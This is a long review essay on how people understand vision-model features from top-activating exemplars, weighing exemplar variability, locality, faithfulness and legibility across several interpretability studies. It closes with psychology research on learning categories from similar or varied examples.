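Plausibility is an awkward measure for this purpose because people write the descriptions but CLIP scores them. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They can't use the vision models themselves to check whether a sentence matches a feature, so they use the same outside scorer for every model to keep its biases constant. They also tried six other scorers, and with every scorer, both supervised models scored higher than all four foundation models and SigLIP scored lowest.

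The six models' medians differ little, however, ranging from 0.253 to 0.274, while unrelated sentences and images score about 0.19. For the stingray feature, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" 0.29. This gap of about 0.03 between naming the main object and giving a better description is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. With whole photographs instead of crops, both descriptions scored 0.312, so the measure did not distinguish them.

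Exemplar variability also affects the plausibility score directly. Plausibility is the dot product t · v̄, where t is the sentence's vector and v̄ is the average of the crops' vectors, all scaled to length 1 before averaging. The clarity score depends on the length of the same kind of average vector, which is shorter when the images differ more. So a person who correctly describes a varied set will tend to score lower than one who correctly describes nine near-identical crops. If features with similar exemplars were found to have more plausible descriptions, part of that relation would come from this arithmetic and would not be evidence of understanding.

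A plausible description can be wrong about the feature. If every crop shows an eye on spotted skin, "spotted skin" fits the images even if the feature responds only to the eye. Agreement among viewers doesn't rule out this error, since ten people can all write "spotted skin".

### Confident and wrong

The results for DINOv2 show how far a sense of understanding can diverge from performance. Its features drew the highest average confidence of the six models, 3.68 out of 5, but it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a good example of interpretable representation.

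Viewers were about as confident with DINOv2 as with the other models, though they had good reason to be less so. All six average confidence ratings lie between 3.38 and 3.68, and DINOv2's is only 0.07 above ViT-B's. Confidence is also a weak guide to plausibility and agreement, with reported correlations of 0.34 and 0.30. Ranking the six models by their published averages gives different but also weak correlations of about 0.26 and −0.20, so the reported figures presumably describe individual features.

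This is a problem for studies that ask people whether an explanation is clear. In Müller and colleagues' study, the participants whose ratings matched their performance knew the correct answer. But someone looking at a feature's exemplars has nothing else to go by. If the exemplars share an obvious theme and the feature responds to something else, nothing on the screen shows the mismatch.

If DINOv2's exemplars look unusually alike, that might explain the confidence, but Colin and colleagues don't report whether this is so. They don't correlate exemplar similarity with any of the human scores, in either the main text or the appendices.

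### What went with the human scores

The property that best predicted performance was locality, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measure it with a formula that compares two ways of adding up a heatmap's n pixel values:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1).

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels are equally hot and the rest are zero, ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is √k. In a heatmap of 100 pixels, H is 1 for a single hot pixel, 0.89 for four, 0.56 for 25 and 0 for all 100. H does not depend on where the pixels are, so four hot pixels in the corners score the same as four in a cluster.

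Across the six models, locality correlated with click scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Colin and colleagues suggest that a concentrated response gives the viewer something definite to look at, while with a diffuse one the viewer has to guess what a large area has in common. They point to DINOv3, which was trained to favor local features and did much better than DINOv2 on clicks.

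They also checked whether a model groups things as people do. Coarse alignment concerns broad judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On THINGS, a large set of human similarity judgements, coarse alignment correlated at about 0.85 with all three human measures. On another dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Fine alignment, which concerns close comparisons such as how alike two species of butterfly look, had no significant relation to any of the measures. The models' accuracy at classifying images or dividing them into regions was not significantly related to the measures either.

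The result for fine alignment bears only indirectly on exemplar variability. Fine alignment measures how well a whole model's ratings of visual similarity match people's judgments, whereas exemplar variability measures how similar one feature's top images are to each other. A model's ratings could match people's judgments closely even if some of its features had exemplars with nothing in common.

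With only six models, all these correlations are fragile. The main text reports 27 of them, and if they were independent, one or two would typically pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. A standard correction for 27 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and only the relation between locality and plausibility meets that. The researchers also concede that locality and coarse alignment may simply occur together in these models, in which case six data points are too few to separate their effects.

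Zimmermann and colleagues found some evidence against locality too. Across hundreds of features, it had no reliable relation with people's performance. They studied ordinary units with the forced-choice test, which may explain the difference, but they compared features, not just whole models.

Even a concentrated response can mislead viewers if they see only where it occurs. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes SAE features whose most active patches are scattered across the image, including one labelled "despair" that responded strongly on a patch of background. In a transformer, information from one patch can influence the activation at another, so a feature may be active in one place because of what is in another. The paper's method is designed to find the patches that cause the response, and the heatmaps that Colin and colleagues used have a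 similar purpose.

Locality is also an expert-side metric, so the study doesn't show that computed scores are useless. It suggests that where a feature responds may be at least as informative as how alike its top images are, but it didn't test how informative that likeness is.

Other computed scores did worse. SigLIP's SAE reproduced the model's activations most accurately of the six, accounting for 90 per cent of their variation. ViT-B's accounted for 72 per cent, but people did far better with its features.

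### Predicting what happens when part of the image disappears

A viewer who understands that a feature responds to a stingray's eyes should be able to predict that covering the eyes will weaken the response more than covering the tail. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, an earlier study by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested people on such predictions. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. The patch reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate it more.

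They tested 18 units, with 50 people on Mechanical Turk for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test, as an estimate of the best that people could do:

| Reference images | Mechanical Turk participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
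| None | 60% | 62% |

People chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without seeing any reference images, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. Seeing the reference images raised people's accuracy by about seven points, to 67 per cent. By the same correction as before, (0.67 − 0.60) / 0.40, the images helped people find the answer on only about one in six of the trials that they couldn't already solve.

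In the original forced-choice test, participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs from the same network. They were evidently far better at telling which image went with the exemplars than which part of it mattered. The same problem arises with stingrays, whose photographs contain both eyes and tails, so a viewer can recognise the right photograph without deciding which of the two matters.

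The pattern of answers fits this explanation. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who had seen the same kind of photographs had a kappa of 0.33. They agreed slightly more, at 0.40, with a program that kept visible whatever was most likely to catch the eye. Many participants seem to have assumed that the unit responds to the most eye-catching part of the picture.

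The comparison with 92 per cent needs some care because some trials were probably close to unanswerable. Both patches were the same fixed size and could cover the relevant part imperfectly, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People did better when the difference in activation was larger. InceptionV1's units also often have several meanings. But the synthetic images, which are supposed to isolate causes, helped no more than photographs.

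*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) adds the missing evidence to the explanation. Along with heatmaps and images that activate the feature strongly or weakly, it includes reconstructions showing what changes when researchers turn the feature up or down. The viewer in that test is a model, which writes a one-sentence description and then uses it to predict which of two images activates the feature more. People might also find such reconstructions helpful, or they might find them as strange as synthetic images.

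### Variance among descriptions instead of images

Researchers can directly measure whether viewers settle on different themes. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study that did this for three ways of generating images to explain a feature. For each of 100 features from DINOv3, four human raters and two AI models saw four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images shared and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the shared concept came across.

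The researchers then turned the descriptions into vectors with CLIP and computed their variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. They don't spell out the formula, but the usual one is

V = Σ wᵢ‖tᵢ − t̄‖² / Σ wᵢ,

where tᵢ is the vector for one description, wᵢ its rating and t̄ the weighted average. If all n vectors have length 1 and the ratings are equal, V is (n − 1)/n times one minus the average similarity between descriptions. In other words, it applies nearly the same calculation as exemplar variability to what viewers wrote instead of what they saw.

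| Method | Average human rating | Lowest and highest rater's average | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 1.02 and 2.77 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 1.31 and 2.24 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.31 and 3.57 | 0.251 |

MACO, which Colin and colleagues used for their synthetic pictures, optimises the pixels directly. DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. EnergyDPS, the new method, steers a generator towards images that activate the feature while keeping them close to natural photographs. EnergyDPS had the highest ratings and the lowest variance.

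The averages in the table don't quite match the detailed results. The four human raters' scores average 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which reverses their order in the table, though EnergyDPS ranks first in both. The raters also differed a great deal. One gave MACO's images an average of 1.02, while another gave them 2.77 and rated EnergyDPS only slightly higher. With only four raters, choosing different people could easily change the size of the result.

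The variances are close together. If the ratings were equal, they would correspond to average similarities between descriptions of about 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70. Any two short phrases are somewhat similar in CLIP's text space, so it would help to know the variance for descriptions of different features. The weighting also gives less influence to disagreement among people who see no clear theme, for whom the explanation has most obviously failed.

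In principle, though, the variance of the descriptions is a better measure of legibility than exemplar variability. Photographs of many kinds of ball differ greatly but should all lead to the description "balls", while nine near-identical stingrays might lead to "stingray", "eyes", "spotted skin" and "sandy seabed". The stingrays would score better on exemplar variability, but the balls would score better on the variance of the descriptions. Agreement doesn't show that a description is correct, so researchers would still have to test it against new images. Zhou and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate ordinary top-activating photographs, so their study doesn't directly compare the two kinds of variance.

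### An experiment on individual features

To settle whether low exemplar variability makes a feature legible, researchers would have to measure variability and legibility on the same features. The existing data from Colin and colleagues would be a start, but it has only about one to three clicks per feature. This was sensible for comparing models, because they found that covering many features gives a better estimate for a whole model than testing each feature repeatedly.

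A better design would use about 200 features from one model, chosen so that variability and locality are uncorrelated and a relation with one couldn't be due to the other. The set would include broad concepts with varied images, such as balls, and narrow ones with nearly identical images. For each feature, about thirty viewers would see its exemplars, and another thirty would do the same tasks after seeing mid-ranked images instead. The second group's results would show how well people can do by clicking on the main object or following some other general hunch.

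Viewers would first rate how alike the exemplars look and how confident they are, then write a description and predict the feature's response to new images. The new images should include near misses, which look very much like the exemplars but barely activate the feature. For the stingray feature, these could be photographs of stingrays with their eyes out of view. Researchers could find candidates by searching for images that an encoder places close to the exemplars but that have low activation. Someone who has only noticed that the exemplars show stingrays will get the near misses wrong, and so will a program that goes by overall similarity.

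If people also made better predictions for features with low variability, including on the near misses, the case for similarity would be much stronger. If they gave these features higher ratings and felt more confident, but predicted no better than the control group, they would be seeing a theme without understanding the feature. The present evidence slightly favours the second outcome, because people were confident about DINOv2's features without being accurate, and in InceptionV1 they recognised the right image much more reliably than the part that mattered. The evidence is weak because neither study measured exemplar variability.

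Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 per participant, or roughly nine cents per response. At that rate, having each of the sixty viewers make one prediction per feature for all 200 features would cost about $1,000, and having them make several per feature would cost a few thousand.

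## Whether the strongest examples show what the feature does

A viewer who correctly identifies what nine exemplars share may still be wrong about most of what the feature does, because the exemplars are the top nine of perhaps 50,000 images, all from one dataset.

Suppose one feature responds strongly to photographs of caged parrots, weakly to photographs of green foliage, and not at all to anything else:

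| Photographs | Number | Activation of each | Total activation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots | 50 | 10 | 500 | 5% |
| Green foliage | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 95% |
| Everything else | 44,950 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The top nine images are all parrots. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, exemplar variability is 0.1, and almost anyone could name the theme. But only about one in a hundred of the images that activate the feature shows a parrot. The feature might even have a single meaning, such as a certain shade of green, which these parrots have the most of.

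The parrots are still worth showing to someone who wants to know what makes the feature respond strongly. Each parrot photograph activates the feature five times as strongly as a foliage photograph, so it probably has more effect on what the model does next. But someone who wants to know why the feature is active on an ordinary photograph will usually be looking at foliage.

The MonoSemanticity score partly avoids this problem because it uses every image, weighted by activation. If the foliage photographs have a similarity of 0.3 to each other and 0.1 to the parrots, the score is 0.28, because 91 per cent of the weight falls on pairs of foliage photographs. But the people whose judgements supported the MonoSemanticity score compared only the sixteen strongest images.

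### Less extreme test images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues used only extreme test images. They mention the criticism that synthetic visualizations may miss whatever drives a feature to, say, 70 per cent of its maximum. The same criticism applies to showing the nine photographs that activate the feature most strongly.

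In the parrot example, a viewer who thinks the feature detects parrots gets every trial right if the stronger test image is always among the images that activate the feature most strongly. If it comes at random from all the images that activate the feature, the viewer recognises a parrot on 1 per cent of trials and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 50.5 per cent.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found a fall for real features too, in tests with people. Klindt and colleagues saw the same tendency with their simulated participant, whether it compared images by colour, by LPIPS or by category label. It appeared for both single neurons and directions found by grouping similar activations, although the directions did better than the neurons at every level of difficulty.

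Some of this fall in accuracy would happen even with a good explanation. In the harder versions of the simulated test, both the reference images and the test images came from a narrower band around the middle of the activation range, so the two test images also became harder to tell apart. A fairer test would move both test images down the range while keeping the gap between their activations constant. If accuracy still fell, the top images would probably be the cause.

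Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in real brains. Vinken and colleagues recorded from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques, in an area with many "face cells", which respond most to faces. They concluded that the top images give an incomplete picture of these cells, which seem to represent objects in general. Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and agree about single neurons, but argue that the top images for directions combining several neurons are much more informative.

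### One neuron with three themes

A feature's strongest examples can have entirely different themes in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and found the sentences that activated it most. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

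To see how common such themes are, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set:

| Ten sentences from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
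| The top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| The collection at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences for random directions shared a theme as often as those for neurons, even though we have no reason to think the model uses random directions. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. That average may be based on few neurons, because the 25 sets in the table are spread across all four collections.

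The paper's main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, which resemble each other whatever the direction means. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection have little to do with those in another. The annotators contributed as well. One found patterns in 56 per cent of the directions examined, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

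Some meanings held across collections. The researchers split each neuron's activations into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one fifth to the next. Chance alone would produce this pattern in 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It appeared in 23 to 30 per cent of pairs within a single collection and in 1.9 per cent in all four. Chance would produce the pattern in all four collections far less often than that, but most of the apparent relations were specific to the collection.

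### What carries over to images

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for the same illusion in images but did not do so. Part of it can be predicted without an experiment, because exemplars can show only what the dataset contains. Many of the exemplars in this research come from ImageNet, which has many categories for dog breeds. The exemplars for a fur feature will probably be dogs in ImageNet, and might be rugs in a dataset of living rooms.

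The problem with random directions could also carry over to vision models, because they too place similar images close together. Klindt and colleagues found that even in untrained networks, the directions they got by grouping activations came out as more interpretable than single neurons, so images can evidently form coherent groups before a network has learned anything.

Still, the percentages for BERT may not apply to vision models. They come from vectors that represent whole sentences, and there was no reason to expect the random directions to be meaningful, whereas an SAE feature at least helps reconstruct the model's activations.

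Researchers could check a feature with little effort by taking its top images from several datasets. If they took three images from each of three datasets, with a similarity of 0.8 within a dataset and 0.1 between datasets, each set of three would have an average similarity of 0.80, but all nine together would average only 0.28. A high average for all nine would be reassuring, but a low one would be ambiguous, because an encoder may represent a drawing and a photograph of the same thing differently.

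### Testing descriptions beyond the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), tested written descriptions of neurons against the whole activation range. In earlier studies, raters usually saw only a neuron's strongest images and judged whether the description fitted them. The description "parrots" would get a perfect score on such a test.

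They measure instead how well the description tracks the neuron over all N images in a dataset:

ρ = (1/N) Σ [(aᵢ − mean of a) / σₐ] × [(cᵢ − mean of c) / σ꜀],

where aᵢ is the activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image shows the described concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the two σs are standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the parrot example, "parrots" scores 0.46, "green foliage" 0.88, and "parrots or green foliage" 0.93.

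To compute this exactly, people would have to look at all 50,000 images for every description, which would cost about $600 per description with three raters. A small random sample wouldn't help with rare concepts. If one image in a thousand contained a parrot, 91 per cent of random samples of 90 images would contain none.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to guess which images show the concept. They express this guess and the activation as distances from their averages, multiply the two, and give images with a large product a high chance of selection. Every other image keeps a small chance. They then weight the images to correct for the uneven selection, so an image thirty times as likely to be selected as under random sampling gets a thirtieth of the weight. The sample still leans towards strongly activating images that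 show the concept, so the rest of the activation range is represented mainly by giving its images more weight. The method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

Raters on Mechanical Turk saw fifteen images at a time and selected those that showed the concept, at six cents per set. With 90 images and two raters, each description cost 72 cents to rate. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and five methods of writing descriptions. Rating all 1,000 descriptions cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the savings.

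Two of the methods, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, use large language models that work from a neuron's strongest images, although MAIA can also generate and edit images. CLIP-Dissect finds a concept with the help of CLIP, and INVERT picks one from the dataset's category labels. The version of Linear Explanations in this study picks the concept that best fits the neuron's activations over their entire range. The table gives each method's average correlation, first when SigLIP alone decided which images showed the concept, then when people did:

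| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

This is good evidence for automated scoring. The human and SigLIP rankings of the five methods were identical on the ViT-B/16 and had the same best and worst methods on the ResNet-50. Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth to second on the ResNet-50, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues had also used SigLIP scores to choose methods for the study, which excluded the weakest ones, and it is harder to agree on an order among good methods than to tell good from bad. Linear Explanations had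 an advantage in the SigLIP scores because it was fitted to SigLIP's labels, but it also came first with people.

A second version of the human results agrees with SigLIP even more closely, but partly because it uses SigLIP's own estimates. Raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one image in a thousand shows a parrot, mistaken reports of parrots will outnumber correct ones by about 150 to one. The researchers therefore combine the raters' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. The version in the table uses a prior of 1 per cent for every image, so if both raters report a parrot, the probability that there is one is 31 per cent. The second version takes its prior from SigLIP, so the same two reports give a probability of 4 per cent if SigLIP's estimate is close to zero and 98 per cent if it is about even.

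The study supports using SigLIP to judge whether a description is accurate. The raters only had to recognise, say, a lizard in a photograph. They never saw a neuron's exemplars or had to work out what the neuron responded to, so their answers don't show whether a computed score can stand in for people's understanding.

Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the methods using large language models didn't do better. They suspect that descriptions written from the strongest images are too specific to fit weaker activations. For example, a language model that saw nine parrots might write "a green parrot on a perch", which wouldn't describe the foliage at weaker activations. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and they also suggest that these methods may be less consistent from neuron to neuron. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving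 the same method the top images in one condition and images from the whole activation range in another. Oikarinen and colleagues also think top images may be enough for SAE features, which tend to have fewer meanings.

Even the best descriptions correlated only weakly with the neurons' activations. A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation. Rating errors account for part of the weak correlation, but single concepts also scored only 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP did the rating.

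### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Synthetic visualizations can take a feature beyond anything in the dataset. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the result has nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. One of their constructions amounts to a new unit with the activation

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

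D is the activation of an existing doughnut unit, and F is that of a feather unit. E is the output of a small classifier, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic picture, the second term is zero, so anyone who visualizes the unit gets a doughnut. The researchers replaced the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A small change to the design could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa.

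Their other method exploits the fact that synthetic pictures activated units in the ResNet-50 they used far more strongly than photographs did. They added parts to the network that stay inactive at any activation level a photograph can produce. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualization, and accuracy didn't change.

Both methods require someone to alter the model, for example a company that wants to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. For units that each stand for one category, they compared how the network processed photographs and visualizations of that category. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, visualizations scored about 0, which means that the network processed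 a visualization for cats no more like a photograph of a cat than like a photograph of a pizza.

Similarity rose in the last third of the layers. Low scores in the earliest layers are not a great concern, because a visualization doesn't need the same colours and edges as a photograph. Low scores in the middle layers matter more, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The check covered one visualization method and only the units in the last layer.

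Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. If you know only that a function's highest value is 1 and its lowest is 0, and which images produce them, you can guess 0.5 for every other image and never be off by more than 0.5. They prove that no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if you know that the function is a neural network. A better guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, such as that the function is a straight line in a single variable or changes very slowly.

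The proof concerns the worst case, and real features are evidently more regular, since people do learn something from synthetic images. But the proof also applies to the photographs that activate a feature most strongly. Someone who knows that a feature responds most strongly to parrots still doesn't know how it responds to foliage. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone can manipulate the top photographs too, so showing them alongside synthetic images isn't a complete safeguard. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

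### VITAL and more recognisable pictures

*VITAL* produces more recognisable pictures by making a picture's activations in several layers resemble those of real images, rather than pushing the feature's activation as high as possible. For a neuron inside the network, the real images are the 50 image patches that activate it most. The program sorts the activations for the picture and for the patches, lines up the two lists, and changes the picture to reduce the differences. For these inner neurons, it also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron's response. This helps to keep the grass behind a bird out of a picture that should show a beak.

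VITAL's pictures did best on all three tasks in the study with 58 participants. When people described a picture of a category in their own words, the typical description scored over 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods on a text encoder's measure of similarity to the category's name. This unprompted test is the most convincing of the three. For inner neurons, people instead rated how well a picture matched the neuron's top images. This rating favoured VITAL, which builds its pictures to resemble images of that kind.

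A follow-up with 42 participants used questions with right and wrong answers. For nine inner neurons, participants answered 95.2 per cent of questions correctly with VITAL (120 of 126), 88.9 per cent with MACO (112) and 87.3 per cent with an older method (110), so VITAL's advantage over MACO was eight answers. For pictures of four categories, VITAL and another method, DeepInversion, both reached 100 per cent. The questions must have been fairly easy, and participants were still less confident about inner neurons than about categories.

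VITAL would probably pass the check that Geirhos and colleagues propose, because it makes the network process a picture much as it processes real images. That is an improvement, but passing would show little more than that VITAL does what it was designed to do. Its pictures for inner neurons are also modelled on the strongest patches, so they have the same bias as those patches. For the feature in the parrot example, VITAL would produce a very recognisable parrot.

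### Legibility and faithfulness

That parrot would be legible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the feature does. A list of all 50,000 activations would be perfectly faithful but too long for anyone to take in.

Making an explanation more faithful to the model sometimes makes it harder for people to understand. When VITAL applies its weighting to the category "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture shows little more than the cap and the colour of the spores, which appear to be what the classifier uses. Without the weighting, it shows the whole mushroom, which people find easier to recognise. The researchers left the weighting out of their standard category pictures and describe the choice as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness. Written descriptions involve a similar choice. When Oikarinen and colleagues used an average of 4.4 concepts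 per neuron instead of one in a version of Linear Explanations, its SigLIP score on the ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29, but a weighted list of four or five concepts is harder to understand than a single word.

A network can also keep classifying pictures correctly when they become harder to recognise. In another VITAL experiment, the researchers added 20 images from outside the category to the real images that guide the picture. The share of pictures that CLIP could recognise fell from 67 to 47 per cent, but the network under study still classified more than 99 per cent of the pictures correctly. CLIP is only a stand-in for a viewer here.

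People's ability to predict activations depends on both whether they can read the exemplars and whether the exemplars show what the feature does, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking. Researchers could separate the two by showing people new images and asking which one fits the exemplars better and which one activates the feature more. People who saw the nine parrots would agree on the first question but do badly on the second whenever the answer was foliage. If they disagreed on the first question, the exemplars would be hard to read.

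Low exemplar variability is relevant to legibility because it may indicate how easily a viewer will find a theme in the nine images shown. But it doesn't measure how the feature responds to the other 49,991 images, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. Choosing explanations by this metric can also favor the less faithful one. Suppose researchers replace six of the nine parrots with foliage to show the weaker part of the feature's range. With the same similarities as before, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.25. Viewers would find it harder to name a theme, but they would no longer expect the feature to ignore leaves. A researcher who preferred low exemplar variability would still choose the original nine parrots.

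## Whether low variability helps a person learn a concept

Someone who views exemplars is learning a category from examples. The exemplars are the training items, and every new image tests whether the viewer has learned the right category. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people learn a category better from similar examples, like the nine parrots, or from more varied ones.

The experiments usually measure how fast people learn the training items and how well they then classify new ones. In their review *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (2022), Raviv, Lupyan and Green conclude that more varied examples make learning harder at first but eventually lead to more general and robust performance. *The role of variability* (2022), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says the review covers over 150 studies in fields from grammar to face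 recognition, and gives the example of infants who struggle to learn the category "dog" because they only see Chihuahuas.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed, and much depends on what the learner already knows and how long the learning lasts. If it held everywhere, selecting features for low exemplar variability would favor explanations that people learn quickly but then apply badly.

### Dot patterns, birds and rocks

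In a classic experiment, Posner and Keele (1968) taught people to sort patterns of dots. Each category had a prototype, such as a triangle or the letter M, and the training patterns were distorted versions of it. People who trained on larger distortions did better on new, highly distorted patterns than people who trained on slight ones. According to the original abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces with its own version of the task, people also classified the prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. They had apparently extracted something like an average from the examples.

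The comparison wasn't quite fair, however. Gorman, whose Indiana University dissertation reviews both sides of this research, points out that participants trained until they reached a set level of accuracy. The group with the more varied patterns needed more trials to get there, so it had more practice. When Hu and Nosofsky (2024) gave both groups the same number of trials, the result reversed. People who had learned from similar patterns did better on new patterns at every level of distortion, including the highest. Gorman cautions that the number of trials may not fully explain the reversal, because Posner and Keele used recognisable prototypes and Hu and Nosofsky used random ones.

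In studies with natural categories, variety mostly helped people learn. In four experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues (2012), people learned categories of birds from either a few examples repeated many times or many examples repeated a few times. Those who saw more examples were better at classifying new species, while those who saw more repetitions were better at classifying the species they had studied. Nosofsky and colleagues (2019) found a similar advantage for variety with ten categories of rock. With the same number of trials, people who studied nine examples of each category classified new rocks better than people who studied three.

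These two studies changed the number of different examples, whereas exemplar variability measures how far apart a fixed number of examples are. They are still relevant because nine almost identical photographs probably teach a viewer little more than one photograph shown nine times. But they don't show that nine very different birds would have taught viewers more than nine moderately different ones.

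The closest match to exemplar variability comes from a study of infants by Perry and colleagues (2010). Over nine weeks, each infant learned names for object categories from just three objects per category. The three were either very similar or very different, according to adults' similarity ratings of every pair. This is nearly the same calculation as exemplar variability, with adults in place of the encoder. All the infants learned the names of the objects they had played with, but those with varied sets were better at applying the names to new objects. The infants with varied sets also learned that shape matters for naming solid objects, and they didn't extend this to things that aren't solid, whereas the infants with similar sets tended to.

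Varied examples can also lead people to draw a category too broadly. Hahn and colleagues (2005) trained people on two categories and let them answer "neither" for new items. People who had seen a more varied category accepted items further from anything they had studied, and they were worse at recognising which items they had actually seen. Generalising this broadly is useful if a feature responds to every kind of ball, but would produce errors if it responds only to tennis balls.

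### What the learner brings

Whether variety helps also depends on prior knowledge. Braithwaite and Goldstone (2015) used worked problems to teach people about sampling with replacement, a topic in probability. Some people got problems with similar stories, and others got a mixture. Those who already knew something about the topic learned more from the mixture, while those who knew little learned more from the similar problems. The researchers suspected that learners must be able to see the common structure before varied examples can help. To test this, they gave some people a short introductory lesson, and those people then benefited more from the varied problems.

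Del Rey and colleagues (1982) found much the same with a physical skill. On a task that required precise timing, athletes did best in new conditions after varied practice, while people with little athletic experience did best after practising at a single speed.

This is probably the best argument from psychology for low exemplar variability. A person with no training in machine learning, looking at exemplars for an unfamiliar feature, may be in the same position as the learners who knew little. They also usually see nine images once and get no feedback, whereas in most of these experiments people practised repeatedly and learned the right answer after each attempt. If varied examples are harder at first and help only later, the viewer may never reach the point where they help.

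On the other hand, people looking at familiar things often already have the relevant knowledge. Most adults can see what a football, a tennis ball and a billiard ball have in common without any practice. Features for subtle textures or abstract patterns would be harder, and a viewer might need to see several similar images before noticing the pattern.

### Why similar examples can mislead

The experiments show that similar examples can lead people to learn too narrow a category. Bayesian models of concept learning explain why this would be a reasonable mistake. In these models, the learner has a set of hypotheses about what the concept covers and updates their probabilities after seeing examples. If the examples are a random sample from the concept, then

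P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ,

where h is a hypothesis that includes all the examples, |h| is the number of items it covers, n is the number of examples, and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was beforehand. A hypothesis that leaves out any of the examples gets a probability of zero.

Under the size principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, the smaller ones gain more support, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is because a large category could have produced many other examples, so it would be a surprising coincidence if all the observed ones fell within a small part of it.

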